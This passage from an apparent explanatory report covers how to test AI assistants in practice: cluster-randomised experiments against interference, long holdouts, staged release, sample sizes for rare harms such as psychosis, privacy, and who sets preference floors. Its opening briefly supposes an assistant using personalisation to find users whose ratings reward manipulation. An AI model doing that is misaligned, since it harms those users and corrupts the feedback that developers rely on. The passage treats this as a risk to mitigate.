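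Personalisation can make both problems worse by letting groups drift apart and by helping an assistant find the few people whose ratings reward manipulation. A group label that improves average utility may also help the assistant identify those people. Developers can reduce this risk by withholding the labels from the assistant and using them to check outcomes for each group. Personalisation might help with the third premise, since more varied answers could make people's writing less alike.

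### Experiments on people who interact

Developers can test the third premise by changing how they run experiments. In an ordinary A/B test, people with and without the new version often affect one another. People without the new version read emails it helped write, and creators produce content for both groups. If developers train the next model on everyone's feedback, each group also affects the version the other receives.

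In the earlier example, an assistant raises a lone user's weekly use by 1 hour, and everyone adds another half hour for each hour that average use rises. Developers could give the assistant to a different share of people in each town.

| Share treated | Rise among treated users | Rise among untreated users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 hours | 0.1 hours | 1 hour |
| 50% | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
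| 100% | 2 hours | – | – |

The difference between treated and untreated people within a town is always 1 hour, but a full release raises use by 2 hours. A larger ordinary test would estimate the 1-hour difference more precisely and still miss the effect of a full release. The interaction is visible only in comparisons between towns, because untreated people change their behaviour as more of their neighbours get the assistant.

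A simpler design gives the new version to everyone in some communities and nobody in others. Holtz and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, compared such a design with an ordinary test on Airbnb, a site for renting accommodation. They assigned a new fee policy to individual listings in one part of the experiment and to whole clusters of similar listings in the other. When a single listing becomes more expensive, some guests book a similar one instead, so the ordinary test counts the same guest as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. If every listing had the new policy, the similar ones would be more expensive too. Holtz and colleagues estimated that this interference accounted for at least about a fifth of the effect in the ordinary test, which means an apparent 10% fall in bookings would really be a fall of 8% or less.

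Most of the interaction has to happen within clusters. Assigning whole schools would not fix the admissions test if all the schools compete for the same university places. If the concern is retraining, developers also need to train a separate model on each group's data.

Clustering reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, because people in the same community resemble one another. With clusters of $n$ people and a correlation of $\rho$ between members, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of $1 + (n-1)\rho$. If 10,000 people live in clusters of 100 and the correlation is 0.05, they provide about as much information as 1,700 unrelated people.

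### Holdout groups and staged release

Developers can test the fourth premise by keeping a random group of users on the old version for a year or longer. This long holdout can reveal habits and tastes that form too slowly for a short test. Developers have to follow people who stop using the product, or the comparison will include only those who were happy enough to stay. They can also give both groups the same version at the end and see whether their choices still differ. But people in the holdout group live among users of the new version, so this design doesn't correct errors from the third premise unless whole communities are kept on the old version. Withholding a safety improvement for a year would also be hard to justify.

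In a staged release, more people receive the new version at each step. Developers can stop if something goes wrong and watch for effects that appear only as the share of users grows. But if they start with enthusiasts or one country, they may mistake differences between places or seasons for effects of the model. Choosing at random the order in which communities receive the new version makes early and late communities comparable. The comparison ends once everyone has the new version, so developers should allow enough time between stages for slow effects to appear.

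Detecting a change in a rare harm takes a very large experiment. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, about the share that OpenAI estimated, and a new version raises this by a fifth. In groups of 10,000, a developer would expect about 7 cases with the old version and 8 with the new one. By a standard calculation, the developer would need roughly 600,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even with perfect diagnosis. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial, but most independent researchers could not.

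### Privacy and the choice of whom to protect

A trial of that kind requires information about people's mental health, and most of the training methods need to know which choices came from the same person or group. Removing names gives limited protection, because a long record of someone's choices can reveal their politics, religion or illness. Very small groups are the hardest to study without identifying anyone, and they are often the ones that averages fail to reflect. Developers could make participation voluntary, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

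People may also change their answers once they know how they will be used. If a floor gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise do badly, users can gain by exaggerating their dislikes. Park and colleagues propose attaching costs to feedback so that honest reporting is the best strategy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies an alternative in which the model answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, but it ignores how strongly people feel, so in the worst case it loses almost all of the achievable average welfare.

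Someone also has to decide which groups to list, how high to set the floors and how much average welfare to give up for them. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine preferences a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Ordinary RLHF makes this choice too, because its weights depend on whom a company happened to recruit as annotators. With an explicit floor, people outside the company at least have something specific to dispute.
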